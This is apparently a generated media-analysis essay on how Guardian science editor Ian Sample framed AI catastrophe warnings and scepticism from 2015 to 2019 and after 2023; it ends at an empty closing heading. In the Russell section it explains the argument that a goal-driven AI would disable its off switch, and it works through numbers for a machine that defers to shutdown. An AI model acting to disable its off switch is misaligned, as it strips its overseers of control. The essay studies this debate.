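# How Ian Sample of the Guardian framed AI warnings and scepticism before and after 2023

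## Who is Ian Sample, and which of the Guardian's AI reports are his?

Ian Sample is the science editor of the Guardian, a British daily newspaper, and a presenter of its podcast *Science Weekly*. He was writing about artificial intelligence well before November 2022, when the company OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought the subject to a mass public. Researchers were already arguing about how dangerous AI might become. Some warned of existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or permanently deprives humanity of control over its future. Others doubted that anyone could build such systems soon, or thought that talk of extinction drew attention away from present harms such as biased decisions, surveillance, false answers and lost jobs. Most newspaper readers learned of this argument from reporters, who chose which researchers to call and whose worries to put in the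 first paragraph. A reader can judge how Sample made those choices, and whether he made them differently after the public warnings of 2023, only from the few articles on AI that carry his name.

### Career

Sample holds a PhD in biomedical materials from Queen Mary's, University of London. Before joining the Guardian in 2003, he edited a journal at the Institute of Physics and reported for the magazine New Scientist. The author pages at National Observer and Common Dreams, both titled *Ian Sample*, give these facts in nearly the same words. His publisher, Penguin, adds that the Association of British Science Writers named him investigative journalist of the year in 2005. His book *Massive* is about the search for the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle.

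AI is a small part of Sample's work. National Observer lists his articles on microscopic plastics in diseased arteries, moths circling lamps, magpies building nests from anti-bird spikes, fruit flies, noisy plants, bats and nuclear fusion. National Observer is a Canadian site with a strong interest in the environment, so its selection leans that way, but the range is typical of a science editor's job. A science editor tends to encounter AI as research, through a new paper, book or lecture. Product launches, regulation and open letters more often go to the technology desk, a division that mattered a good deal in 2023.

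### Framing, and six questions to ask of an article

Framing means the choices of emphasis, source, order and wording by which a reporter tells readers what the problem is, who is to blame and what to do about it. Two accurate reports can frame the same event in opposite ways. Roe and Perkins applied the idea to AI in *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’*. They collected 671 headlines from the British news media between January and May 2023 and found a "complex and at times paradoxical portrayal" of the technology. A sample of that size shows the general tone of a national press, but one reporter's handful of articles needs closer reading.

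Six questions help with that reading. The first is who speaks first, because the opening voice usually sets the terms on which readers hear everyone else. The second is whom else the reporter names and how he describes them, since a "pioneer" and a "campaigner" may hold the same opinion. The third is whether anybody disagrees, and how far down the page. The fourth is whether the harm described is human extinction or something like a loan refused for reasons nobody can explain. The fifth is what remedy anyone offers. The sixth is what Sample says in his own voice, which carries particular weight in a news report because convention keeps a reporter's opinions out. If he states that a system is dangerous without citing a source, he is vouching for the claim himself.

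Two labels follow from the answers. A warner is someone the reporter presents as alerting the public to a danger from AI. A sceptic is someone he presents as doubting a claim about AI, and it matters which claim. A person may doubt that AI will escape human control, that it is as clever as its makers claim, or both. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, for years a critic of the claims made for chatbots, also signed the best-known warning of 2023.

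Subeditors, rather than reporters like Sample, normally write a newspaper's headlines and standfirsts (the sentence or two beneath the headline), and they sometimes get the story wrong. The Science Media Centre's *When headlines go wrong* describes a Guardian subeditor who put an inaccurate headline and strapline on a story about research into autistic traits by the psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen. Baron-Cohen was unhappy enough to write about it in New Scientist. An alarming headline over a Sample article is therefore evidence about the Guardian, and is evidence about Sample only if the article itself is also alarming.

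Genre also affects how much opinion Sample can express. In his 2019 review of *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell's book on the control of AI, he could praise or dismiss an argument in a way that a news story would not allow. A preview of a lecture normally quotes only the lecturer, which makes it a single-source report, a news article with only one outside expert in it. Sample's 2026 report on the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge is an example. Readers can infer little about a reporter's view of dissent from the lack of a dissenting voice in such a piece. Sample had more choice earlier, when he or an editor decided that Wooldridge's lecture deserved an article.

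### The 2023 warnings

The phrase "the 2023 warnings" refers to three events that spring. The first was an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks. The economic historian Robert Skidelsky (2023) dates it to 22 March, and newspapers reported it a week later. The letter, reprinted in Daily Maverick's *Pause giant AI experiments, Musk and other experts urge* (2023), called on laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. *Elon Musk joins tech leaders in call for pause* (Fitzgerald, 2023) lists Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Stuart Russell among the signatories. More than 30,000 people had signed within six months, but no pause followed, and the organiser,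 Max Tegmark, told the Guardian that he had never expected the companies to stop. The second warning came on 1 May, when Geoffrey Hinton, a founding figure of modern AI, announced that he had left Google. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) quotes him as writing that he wanted to "talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this impacts Google", and reports his comment that the company had behaved very responsibly. The third warning, on 30 May, was a single sentence saying that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Russell and Yoshua Bengio, who like Hinton had won the Turing Award, signed it. So did the heads of three leading laboratories, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not. In the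 Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, also named misinformation and malicious use as immediate risks, and asked governments to confront both these and the future danger.

### Who reported them for the Guardian

The Guardian's report of the pause letter is a useful test of the six questions and another reason to distrust headlines. News Sniffer, a site that logs changes to news articles, holds two versions of The Guardian's *Elon Musk joins call for pause in creation of giant AI* (2023), about four hours apart. The standfirst of the first version named Wozniak and engineers from DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Google and Amazon, who "raise alert over risks as UK government shuns regulation". The second left out Wozniak, the companies and the government, and described more than 1,000 experts urging delay until the world could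 be confident that the effects would be good. The framing shifted from worried insiders and a careless government to experts asking for time. The text of the article hardly changed. Somebody put the company names into alphabetical order and changed "thinktank" to "research institute".

The article quotes the signatories first, then Altman, whom they cite in support. The science secretary, Michelle Donelan, defends the government's new white paper on AI, which gave regulators no new powers, while Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute and Labour's Lucy Powell attack it as too weak and too slow. All the disagreement in the article is about the government's response, and nobody quoted disputes the letter. The article presents the harm as a race to build minds that their makers cannot control, and the remedy as a pause or, failing that, state intervention. The reporter also states,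 without attributing the claim to anyone, that OpenAI's systems are more powerful than the company knows at release. The reporter hints at distance only by calling the institute behind the letter "longtermist", in quotation marks. Longtermists give great moral weight to the far future.

That framing favours the people giving the warnings, but it can't be attributed to Sample, because neither stored version of the article has a byline and nothing else connects it to him. The byline on the Guardian's news report of Hinton's resignation is also unconfirmed.

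The other pieces have firmer attributions. *Risk of extinction by AI should be global priority, say experts* (Abdul, 2023) covered the one-sentence statement on the day of its release. Alex Hern, a technology journalist, interviewed Hinton. *AI Utopia or dystopia?* (Rose, 2023), for the Guardian Weekly of 14 July, asked technology experts for their best and worst cases. The good news came first, beginning with a forecast that by 2029 a computer will be able to pass for a human, while the standfirst raised the possibility that AI "could just decide to wipe us all out". This layout is itself a frame, since it gives extinction and a cure for cancer equal prominence before any expert is quoted.

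This division of work continued after 2023. Jared Kaplan, the chief scientist of Anthropic, called letting AI systems train themselves to become more powerful "the ultimate risk" in an interview with the Guardian's UK technology editor, Booth (2025), in *'Ultimate risk'*. Sample's own podcast has also brought in colleagues to discuss AI. Hern, then UK technology editor, explained the second global AI summit to Sample's co-presenter, Madeleine Finlay, in The Guardian's *Election risks, safety summits and Scarlett Johansson* (2024). In September 2026 Sample hosted a live episode about AI and the mind with Michael Safi, who presents the Guardian's AI series, *Black Box*.

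Reporters on the science desk sometimes cover the same people, so it is easy to credit Sample with a colleague's article. Nicola Davis, a science correspondent, wrote the 2021 Guardian interview in which Stuart Russell said that AI experts were "spooked". A reader might well attribute it to Sample, who had reviewed Russell's book two years earlier. A second Russell article from before ChatGPT would make Sample look markedly more preoccupied with catastrophe than his own articles do. Coverage of Wooldridge could cause the same confusion. Davis interviewed him in December 2023 about his Royal Institution Christmas lectures, for The Guardian's *Can machines ever be like us?* (2023), more than two years before Sample's report on him.

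### What Sample was doing in 2023

A search found no article by Sample on the pause letter, Hinton's departure or the extinction statement, though one may exist. If he wrote nothing about them, the most likely explanation is that other reporters covered these events. His silence would then reflect how the Guardian divides its work, and would be poor evidence that he found the warnings unconvincing. It still leaves a gap in any comparison of his writing before and after 2023, because a change of mind would be easiest to see in his coverage of these events.

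The podcast fills a little of that gap. In January 2023, two months before the pause letter, Sample devoted an episode to ChatGPT, The Guardian's *How will ChatGPT transform creative work?* (2023). He asked Professor John Naughton how the chatbot works and the author Patrick Jackson how it would change publishing. On 4 May, three days after Hinton's announcement, he returned to AI in The Guardian's *How AI is making non-invasive mind reading a reality* (2023). The neuroscientist Alex Huth and his colleagues had trained a decoder, built on a precursor of ChatGPT, to work out from brain scans the gist of a story that a person was hearing or imagining. The episode dealt with the danger of losing mental privacy. Its timing may mean little, since the research was news in its own right and the programme may have planned the episode before Hinton spoke.

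None of the episodes of The Guardian's *Science Weekly* between 15 June and 17 August 2023 took up the pause letter or the extinction statement. They covered subjects such as orcas that ram boats and deep-sea mining. The closest Sample came was a conversation with the neuroscientist Christof Koch and the philosopher David Chalmers about a 25-year-old bet on whether science would explain consciousness. The episode listing starts a fortnight after the extinction statement, so it doesn't show what he broadcast in the first days after the statement came out.

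His clearest appearance alongside the debate came on 2 November 2023, while Britain was hosting the first global AI safety summit. Sample joined Finlay, in the words of the programme's blurb, "to look on the bright side". The Guardian's *Nuclear fusion, new drugs, better batteries* (2023) covered what AI could do for science, and Finlay also spoke to Mihaela van der Schaar, an expert in machine learning in medicine, about patient care. The episode is weak evidence of scepticism about the summit, because a producer may well have written the blurb, and in a week full of talk about danger the programme's makers may only have wanted a subject that the rest of the paper had not already covered.

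## Which scientists did he present as warning of catastrophe, and which as sceptics, before ChatGPT?

Before ChatGPT, the scientist Sample most often presented as warning of catastrophe was Stuart Russell, who teaches computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-wrote the leading textbook on AI. Russell featured prominently in Sample's 2017 news report on autonomous weapons. In October 2019 he was Sample's guest on *Science Weekly*, and Sample's review of his book appeared six days later. Far fewer scientists who disagreed with Russell appear in Sample's work from this period. The opposing view comes from the British government in the 2017 report and from an American thinktank in the review. Sample's most recent pre-ChatGPT article in which a named academic casts doubt on the idea of human-like machines is from 2015.

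### Killer robots, 2017 and 2018

Autonomous weapons choose and attack targets without a person approving each attack. Sample's report on them, "Ban on killer robots urgently needed, say scientists", published on 13 November 2017, opens with a scene retelling the film *Slaughterbots*, an eight-minute drama in which a company shows off palm-sized drones that recognise faces and carry explosives. Unknown attackers get hold of the drones and kill politicians and student activists. Russell narrated the film and released it with the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that later organised the 2023 pause letter. Campaigners screened it in November 2017 at a United Nations meeting on conventional weapons in Geneva.

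This opening shows readers the danger happening before anyone has argued that it is likely. Sample then quotes two scientists, Russell and the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who both want a ban. The only argument against a ban comes from the UK government, which had said in 2015 that humanitarian law already covered such weapons. Sample quotes no scientist who doubts the danger, so the dispute looks like one between experts who understand the technology and officials who would rather not act.

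The article describes a catastrophe but not an existential risk, because people in the film aim the drones at other people and nobody loses control of a machine that has its own plans. In his closing address to the camera, Russell says that the film shows what happens when someone combines and miniaturises "technologies that we already have", which would make autonomous weapons a present harm, however futuristic they look on screen. The article is therefore not early evidence that Sample worried about human extinction.

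Sample could have quoted the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who had argued the opposite since at least 2013. In IEEE Spectrum's *Warfighting Robots Could Reduce Civilian Casualties*, Arkin argued that a robot has no need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target, and that it would not kill out of anger or revenge. If such machines came to obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, he thought, there might even be a moral duty to use them. He admitted that large technical problems remained, and he opposed a ban before the research had been done but did not rule out a later one. Quoting Arkin would have improved the article more than the government's position did, because he accepted that the weapons were feasible and still disputed the conclusion.

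The best-known attack on the film came too late for Sample to use. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington thinktank, published *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* in IEEE Spectrum on 22 December 2017. He judged the film excellent propaganda but a failure as an argument. He pointed out that armies were already working on ways to jam or shoot down small drones, and that chicken wire would stop the ones in the film. Russell and three co-authors replied in January that autonomous weapons could still plausibly become weapons of mass destruction, since one attacker could launch them in huge numbers.

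Matt McFarland of CNN, writing the day after Sample, framed the film differently by making the campaigners' tactics part of his story. He noted that in 2015 they had relied on petitions and open letters in academic language, and that now they were warning of "slaughterbots", a change he called "sensationalistic".

Sample returned to the subject on 18 July 2018 in *Thousands of leading AI researchers sign pledge against killer robots* (Sample, 2018), a reprinted extract of which carries his byline. The signatories promised to take no part in developing, making, trading or using lethal autonomous weapons. The pledge depended on researchers' consciences, whereas the remedy in the 2017 article was a treaty. *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge* (Conn, 2018), the Future of Life Institute's announcement, put the total at more than 160 companies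 and organisations and 2,400 individuals. The Guardian's headline refers to "thousands of leading AI researchers", but the individuals also included engineers, entrepreneurs and "others".

In the extract, Sample states in his own voice that the military is among the largest funders and users of AI, and that more sophisticated weapons are coming. He links the pledge to that week's news of a £2bn plan for the Tempest, an RAF fighter able to fly without a pilot. He then reports British ministers' assurance that they are not developing lethal autonomous weapons and that people will always control the weapons they deploy, and begins the next sentence with "But the campaigners warn". As in 2017, politicians offer the reassurance and the people raising the alarm respond to it.

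The Future of Life Institute was involved in both stories. Its co-founder Max Tegmark had also been Sample's guest the previous summer, in The Guardian's *Being human in the age of artificial intelligence* (2017), to discuss what would follow the arrival of a superintelligence, meaning a machine far more capable than people at nearly everything. One small organisation was therefore connected to three of Sample's pieces on AI in less than a year. This needn't mean that he shared its views. The institute was good at producing things that a science desk could report on a given day, such as a film premiere or a long list of signatures, whereas Arkin had an argument but no comparable event or release to report.

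### Russell's case, as Sample told it

Russell's book *Human Compatible* came out in October 2019. The Guardian released its interview with him, *Stuart Russell on why now is the time to start thinking about superintelligent AI* (2019), on 18 October. The episode's description names Sample as the interviewer and introduces Russell as the man who "wrote the book on artificial intelligence. Literally." Much of the book's impact came from Russell's standing in the field. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020), written by a blogger who took the danger seriously, valued the book partly as proof that top scientists now thought AI safety worth a book.

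Sample's review of Russell's *Human Compatible* followed on 24 October. He found the argument "convincing" and called the work "the most important book on AI this year". Of his pieces from before ChatGPT, this review is the clearest evidence of what he thought about existential risk, because he endorses the warning himself. The Apple Books page uses his verdict to promote the book, crediting the Guardian but not naming Sample.

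The argument that convinced him is about the off switch. Russell argues that a sufficiently intelligent machine with a fixed goal will have a reason to disable its off switch, because it will work out that it can't achieve the goal once it is off. It doesn't need to fear death or want to live. People therefore can't rely on turning a dangerous machine off, which is most people's first answer to the problem. The same reasoning applies to almost any goal, including a harmless one, so Russell thinks the real mistake is the usual way of building AI, which is to give a machine an objective and let it optimise.

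Sample also explains Russell's remedy, which is to build machines that are uncertain about their goals. Such a machine aims only to satisfy human preferences, but it does not know at first what they are and has to learn them from how people behave. If someone reaches for the off switch, the machine can infer that it was probably about to do something unwelcome.

Some invented numbers show why such a machine would leave the switch alone. Suppose it estimates a 60% chance that its owner would like its plan, which is worth +10, and a 40% chance that the owner would hate it, which is worth −10. If it disables the switch and goes ahead, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it leaves the switch working, the owner lets a good plan run and stops a bad one, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The advantage of deferring disappears if the machine becomes certain of what its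 owner wants, and it shrinks if owners often press the switch by mistake. Russell's proposal is therefore a direction for research and still some way from a finished safeguard.

Sample kept two of Russell's qualifications that a reviewer seeking drama might have dropped. Russell thinks the work may take another 80 years, and he worries less about sudden destruction than about enfeeblement, in which people hand the running of their civilisation to machines and gradually lose the ability to run it themselves. Gilbey (2019), reviewing *Human Compatible* for Times Higher Education, picked out the same ending and noted Russell's debt to E. M. Forster's 1909 story *The Machine Stops*. Permanent enfeeblement would still count as an existential risk, but a warning about it is less dramatic than one about killer drones.

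Sample's handling of Russell's timescale looks sober compared with the Daily Telegraph's. *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?* (Dihal, 2020) retells an episode from the book in which Russell told a private meeting of the World Economic Forum, off the record, that superintelligence might arrive within his children's lifetime. Within two hours, the Telegraph had published an article illustrated with rampaging Terminators.

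### The researchers who "ridicule such fears"

Sample was less careful with Russell's opponents. In his review, he mentions AI researchers who "ridicule such fears" but names none of them, and the word "ridicule" makes them seem to have no reason for rejecting the fears. The only opponent he identifies is the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US thinktank that gave out an award for Luddism. He describes the whole debate as "dismal" and close to tribalism.

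The thinktank was an odd choice to represent scientific doubt. ITIF (2016) announced that its annual Luddite Award for 2015 had gone to "alarmists" about an AI apocalypse, who won 27% of a public vote. The nine other nominees included campaigners for a ban on killer robots and states that had banned red-light cameras. ITIF argued that panic would frighten off investment and delay the benefits of AI, but this is a claim about economic policy and has little bearing on whether a superintelligent machine would escape control. The thinktank's president, Robert Atkinson, even said he did not consider Elon Musk or Stephen Hawking, the best-known people behind the alarm, to be Luddites. The award was also almost four years old by the time of the review.

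Sample could easily have found better opponents, because Russell had named them. Russell answers them one at a time in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, a magazine article based on a chapter of the book. The computer scientist Andrew Ng had compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell replies that when to start on a problem depends on how long the solution will take as well as on when the problem will arrive. Yann LeCun, then in charge of AI research at Facebook, had said that machines would have no instinct for self-preservation unless people built one in. Russell repeats the off-switch argument that staying switched on is useful for nearly every goal, so nobody has to build the instinct in.

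The roboticist Rodney Brooks had raised a harder objection, that a program clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of its goals would surely understand that it was causing people problems. Russell replies that it might understand this and carry on anyway, because nothing in its goal requires it to avoid causing problems.

Russell also used the word "tribalism" in that article. He suspected that researchers who denied the possibility of superintelligence were defending their field against what they took to be an attack. So when Sample wrote that the debate was close to tribalism, he was describing the whole debate in much the same way that Russell, a participant, had described the other side. Russell's diagnosis may well be fair in some cases, since he quotes people at conferences who reasoned that calculators had never taken over the world. But Brooks's objection is about what intelligence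 involves, and a reader of Sample's review would not learn that such an objection existed.

Three weeks earlier, on 2 October, David Leslie had made a related point in a hostile review of the book in the journal Nature. Leslie, an ethics fellow at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI, praised its treatment of ethics and the misuse of AI but rejected its central fear. He argued that Russell had reduced intelligence to the efficient pursuit of objectives, and that the book's examples showed how little this definition captured. He struggled, for instance, to see any intelligence in a household robot that cooks the family cat to feed a hungry child. He thought the real control problem was how to restrain the "triumphalist creators" of AI.

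The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made a similar case in *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'* (2019), but the New York Times published it a week after Sample's review, so he can't have drawn on it. She argued that nobody will simply insert goals into a generally intelligent machine. She expected its goals to develop with the rest of its intelligence as it lives among people, and common sense to temper them, though she conceded that she could not prove this. Russell's distinction between knowing what people value and caring about it is a strong reply to Brooks, and probably to the cat as well. It is less clearly a reply to Mitchell, who doubts that the two can develop separately. Competent people disagreed about this, and neither side had settled it.

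In Sample's defence, he was reviewing a book in limited space and had no duty to survey the field. He found the argument convincing and was right to tell his readers so. Other favourable reviewers did much the same. Gilbey, who taught computer science at Aberystwyth, named no sceptics either. Mark Vernon, a psychotherapist who reviewed the book unfavourably in the Church Times, also ignored the technical dispute, complaining instead that Russell had nothing to say about the spiritual intelligence of Hildegard and Dante. Dihal, a specialist in how people tell stories about AI, questioned the book's priorities most directly. Writing for physicists, she admired the prose and the explanations but thought that too many authors were writing about superintelligence when algorithmic injustice was more pressing.

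This defence works for the verdict and the lack of interviews with opponents, but less well for what Sample wrote about the opponents themselves. Since he described how sceptics behaved, he could also have named LeCun or Brooks and given the objection in a line, without weakening his praise for Russell. A reader who knew only this review would reasonably conclude that the sceptics were scoffers and lobbyists.

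Sample had treated sceptics differently four years earlier. Truthdig's *Will the Machines Ever Rise Up?* quotes his 2015 Guardian article of the same name, in which he attributed a surge of interest in AI to "apocalyptic pronouncements from scientists and entrepreneurs" and cited Musk's remark that AI might be humanity's greatest existential threat. The word "apocalyptic" distances Sample from the warnings. In a longer extract, in Hot Air's *Will the machines ever rise up?* (2015), he explains that general intelligence, the ability to learn from one situation and apply it to another, could be decades away in computers. He reports early progress at the London company DeepMind, whose program had learned to play old video games, and then turns to Nigel Shadbolt, a professor of artificial intelligence at Southampton University, who stresses the hurdles that remain. Shadbolt is sceptical about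 how soon such machines could exist, which is a narrower doubt than Brooks's or Leslie's, but Sample names him and presents him as an expert. An explainer leaves more room for an expert sceptic than a review does, so the difference between 2015 and 2019 may owe as much to the type of article as to any change in Sample's views.

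## How much attention did he give to present harms before ChatGPT?

Shadbolt, the sceptic in Sample's 2015 explainer, accepts in the extract that Truthdig printed that people could build systems that threaten humanity's existence. They might inadvertently give the systems control over parts of life, and the systems might then do something unexpected. He denies only that the machines would threaten humanity of their own volition. "The danger is not artificial intelligence, it's natural stupidity," he told Sample. Over the next four years, Sample wrote more about careless and self-interested uses of AI than about machines escaping control. Of his ten articles on AI from before ChatGPT with a confirmed byline, six deal mainly with present harms, four with catastrophe and none with an achievement.

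The earliest of the six, from 19 July 2017, is about accidents. Alan Winfield, professor of robot ethics at the University of the West of England, wanted every robot to carry a flight recorder like an aircraft's. In *The case for an Ethical Black Box*, Winfield (2017) argues that nobody could properly investigate a robot accident without one, and notes that Sample covered the proposal. Genethique's *An ethical black box urgently required for robots* (2017), a summary of Sample's article, says the device would record the robot's decisions, the reasons for them, its movements, and what its cameras and microphones picked up. The robot could also use the record to explain its behaviour to users in simple language. A flight recorder is useful after an accident that people survive, so the proposal suits present harms but has little bearing on the danger that worried Russell.

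### Three articles in five days

The Guardian began a series on AI on 1 November 2017 with an article by Sample headlined "Artificial intelligence risks GM-style public backlash, experts warn", which Hobson reprinted in *Stop the Robots*. "GM-style" refers to public hostility to genetically modified food. A backlash is an odd harm to put first, because the harm would be to AI itself. Sample's list of researchers' concerns begins with the fear that a backlash could deprive society of the technology's benefits, and he cites evidence to a House of Lords inquiry in which Imperial College London and University College London both made the GM comparison. From the headline alone, a reader might take the article for advice to an industry on protecting its reputation.

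Most of the article, however, is about harm to people. Sample describes an image-recognition system that labelled cooks as women even when they were balding men, and tools for policing and for assessing prisoners that discriminated against black people. He explains that a system trained on biased data can reproduce the bias. He partly blames the industry's workforce, noting that men made up four in five technical hires at Google and Facebook. He also describes the death of an American driver whose Tesla, on autopilot, failed to detect a truck crossing the highway. Federal investigators criticised the company for releasing the system without sufficient safeguards. In the next sentence Sample notes, without drawing the connection himself, that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, is one of the most vocal advocates of AI safety. The 2015 explainer had included Musk among those warning about existential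 risk.

Sample's strongest statement in his own voice is about oversight. He writes that responsibility for safe and ethical AI lies "almost exclusively with the companies that build them", and that no organisation is equipped to investigate bad decisions or accidents. This is too sweeping, because his own account of the Tesla crash relies on an official investigation. But it shows that he was willing to assert a present harm himself, as he later endorsed Russell's argument about superintelligence.

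The worry about bias and lost jobs in the article comes largely from people who build AI or teach others to build it. Five of the seven named people who give their views are computer scientists. Wendy Hall of Southampton University had just co-chaired a review which found that AI could add £630bn to the British economy by 2035, so she was not hostile to the technology. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales wanted limits on the use of technology to influence voters, and Maja Pantic of Imperial College feared that sudden job losses could cause civil unrest. The two who are not computer scientists are Kate Crawford, co-director of the AI Now Institute in New York, which studies the social effects of AI, and Mark Walport, the government's former chief scientist. The article includes no views from employees of AI companies.

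Nobody disputes the harms, just as no scientist in the killer-robots report twelve days later disputed the danger of the weapons. The only disagreement is about the remedy. Crawford wants strong independent watchdogs to hold the big companies to account. Walport, who oversaw most public funding of British research, is wary of regulation that might hamper it and would rather monitor AI tools continuously once they are in use. Nobody mentions extinction. The closest anyone comes is in the last line, where Robert Fisher, a computer scientist at Edinburgh, says that more ambitious projects can lead to "more wide-ranging disasters".

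The following day, *Big tech firms' AI hiring frenzy leads to brain drain at UK universities* (Sample, 2017) drew on a confidential Guardian survey of leading research universities. They were losing scientists to technology firms that paid two to five times as much, and some of the best young researchers were leaving for salaries of £80,000 to £200,000. One senior academic feared a "missing generation" of teachers and researchers. Proposed remedies included part-time posts, industry secondments and higher pay. This time a company replied, through Chris Bishop, who ran Microsoft's research laboratory in Cambridge. He said that the movement of researchers in both directions benefited everyone, and that luring students away too early would hurt the industry as well. The damage comes from the hiring boom rather than from anything AI does, so the article is about a present harm only if the term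 is defined broadly.

*Computer Says No* (Sample, 2017), published on 5 November, deals with automated decisions that people cannot trace or challenge. Sample calls fairness, accountability and transparency one of the most crucial areas of AI research, and reports that the AI Now Institute had urged public agencies in criminal justice, healthcare, welfare and education to ban "black box" AIs, whose decisions nobody can explain. The phrase had meant nearly the reverse in July, when Winfield's black box was a recorder that investigators could open after an accident. Winfield and the institute both wanted people to be able to find out why a machine had acted as it did. A letter to the paper on 10 November, *Swift action needed to set framework for AI and machine learning* (The Guardian, 2017), cited Sample's article and agreed that the concerns were real, though it began with the good that machine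 learning could do in health and public services.

### Inequality, and an oath for mathematicians

The following September, Sample (2018) interviewed the Nobel prize-winning economist before a lecture in London for *Joseph Stiglitz on artificial intelligence*. The article's tone on jobs is fairly calm. Sample cites the Bank of England's chief economist, who warned that "large swathes" of the workforce face unemployment, alongside a report in which PricewaterhouseCoopers argued that AI may create as many jobs as it destroys. Stiglitz separates AI that replaces workers from AI that helps them. He doubts that radiologists will disappear, since reading scans is only part of their work. He expects machines to replace some drivers, cashiers and call-centre staff entirely, but thinks society could lessen the harm by hiring more people, at decent wages, in schools, hospitals and care homes.

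Stiglitz is more worried about what companies do with personal data. Monopolies used to exploit their customers by raising the price for everyone. Now a company can combine a person's searches with a record of the shops she visits, work out that she is willing to pay more, and charge her more. Stiglitz suspects that AI has made it easier to earn money by exploiting people than by making a better product. He wants the public to decide, through government, what data companies may store, use and merge. He also wants tougher competition law and more bargaining power for workers. He dismisses a universal basic income, an unconditional payment to everyone, as a cop-out.

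Sample accepts Stiglitz's account of the harms but questions his proposed measures, remarking that they are broad and that "it is hard to see how they could be brought in swiftly". He quotes no other economist on whether companies really do price in this way, or whether it harms customers on balance. The subeditor's headline quotes Stiglitz as saying "We're going towards a more divided society", but omits his condition that this will happen if policy does not change. In the interview he adds that "none of this is inevitable". Sample's own first sentence is gloomy too, imagining how hard it must be for Stiglitz to remain an optimist.

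Sample (2019), in *Maths and tech specialists need Hippocratic oath, says academic*, reported a proposal by Hannah Fry, a mathematician at University College London. She wanted mathematicians and computer engineers to swear, as doctors do, to consider how others might use their work and to pursue only what does society no harm. *A Hippocratic Oath for data science*, a reply in The Conversation, quotes the passage in which she complains that ethics is "a bolt-on at best" in mathematics, whereas medical students learn it from day one. The reply questions the need for an oath and calls for more data literacy instead. Like the weapons pledge of 2018, Fry's oath depends on individual conscience. It would do little about the pricing that troubled Stiglitz, because a company whose mathematician refuses to build such a system can hire another.

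### How he wrote about AI's successes

There is less evidence of how Sample handled good news. The Guardian reported on two DeepMind programs, one that taught itself the board game Go (AlphaGo Zero, 2017) and one that predicts the shapes of proteins, but the bylines on those reports are unconfirmed. The remaining evidence is passages in articles on other subjects.

In the 2015 explainer, Sample used DeepMind's phrase "baby steps" to describe its game-playing program. According to Truthdig, he complained that the television drama *Humans* "bolsters the misconception" that human-like AI is near. Murray Shanahan, then professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College, told him that such AI was "possible but unlikely" between 2025 and 2050 and increasingly likely after that. Two years later, in his article on the universities, Sample listed Shanahan among academics who had taken posts at DeepMind.

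By then Sample's tone was more admiring. His first two articles of November 2017 share an explanatory paragraph that ranks AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaGo Zero, among the most striking recent advances. Sample presents the paragraph as an explanation of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its actions. But his example, a translation program that compares its attempts with existing translations, is closer to supervised learning, in which a program learns from correct answers. He mentions risks only outside this paragraph, and they concern who owns the technology and who oversees it. The article on universities describes DeepMind as both a scientific success and an employer of about 200 researchers, many of them from Oxford and University College London.

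In the Stiglitz interview, Sample puts success and risk closer together. He describes a system at Addenbrooke's hospital in Cambridge that marks up the prostate gland on patients' scans, so that doctors spend less time planning radiotherapy and patients start treatment sooner. In the next paragraph he writes that well-trained AIs are now better than radiologists at spotting breast tumours and other cancers. This was a large claim to make in 2018, and he names no study to support it. He uses it to raise a question about radiologists' jobs.

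### What the count leaves out

The ten articles are a small sample, limited to those that a search could find and confirm. Three more pieces would add to the present harms if Sample wrote them, but their bylines are unconfirmed. The Guardian's *AI watchdog needed to regulate automated decision-making, say experts* (2017) called for a body to protect people from discrimination by automated systems. Slashdot's *AI Will Create 'Useless Class' Of Human, Predicts Bestselling Historian* (2016) summarises a Guardian article on Yuval Noah Harari, who feared that machines would outdo people at mental work and leave billions with nothing useful to do. The third, an early 2020 explainer on AI-faked video and audio reproduced in skimmth.is' *What is a deepfake?*, reports that 96% of the 15,000 deepfake videos found online in September 2019 were pornographic. It predicts more harassment and fraud, and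 a loss of trust that lets liars dismiss genuine footage, but describes as unlikely the prospect of a war started by a fake of a world leader launching a nuclear attack.

The result also depends on how one sorts the articles. The four on catastrophe are the 2015 explainer, the two on autonomous weapons and the review of Russell's book. If the weapons count as a present harm, as Russell's remark about existing technologies would suggest, the balance becomes eight to two in favour of present harms. If the weapons still count as catastrophe and Sample's podcast interviews with Tegmark and Russell are added, each group has six. Half of the articles on present harms come from a single week, when the Guardian was running a series, so they may reflect an editor's plan as much as Sample's interests. The latest of the ten articles dates from October 2019, which leaves three years before ChatGPT with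 no confirmed article.

Atkinson's design conference paper *‘The Robots are Coming!’* (2017) allows a rough comparison with the rest of the Guardian. He took what he called a "quick look" at the Guardian and its sister paper, the Observer, and listed 34 significant articles on AI over 18 months. He found that most of the recent coverage combined admiration for the technology with serious concern about its effect on the social order. He did not explain how he chose the articles, and he counted both lost jobs and machines taking over as effects on the social order, so we can't tell from his finding which was the greater concern in the coverage. Sample wrote only one of the listed articles, while Alex Hern and John Naughton wrote four each.

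## What changed in his sources, tone and subjects after ChatGPT and the 2023 warnings?

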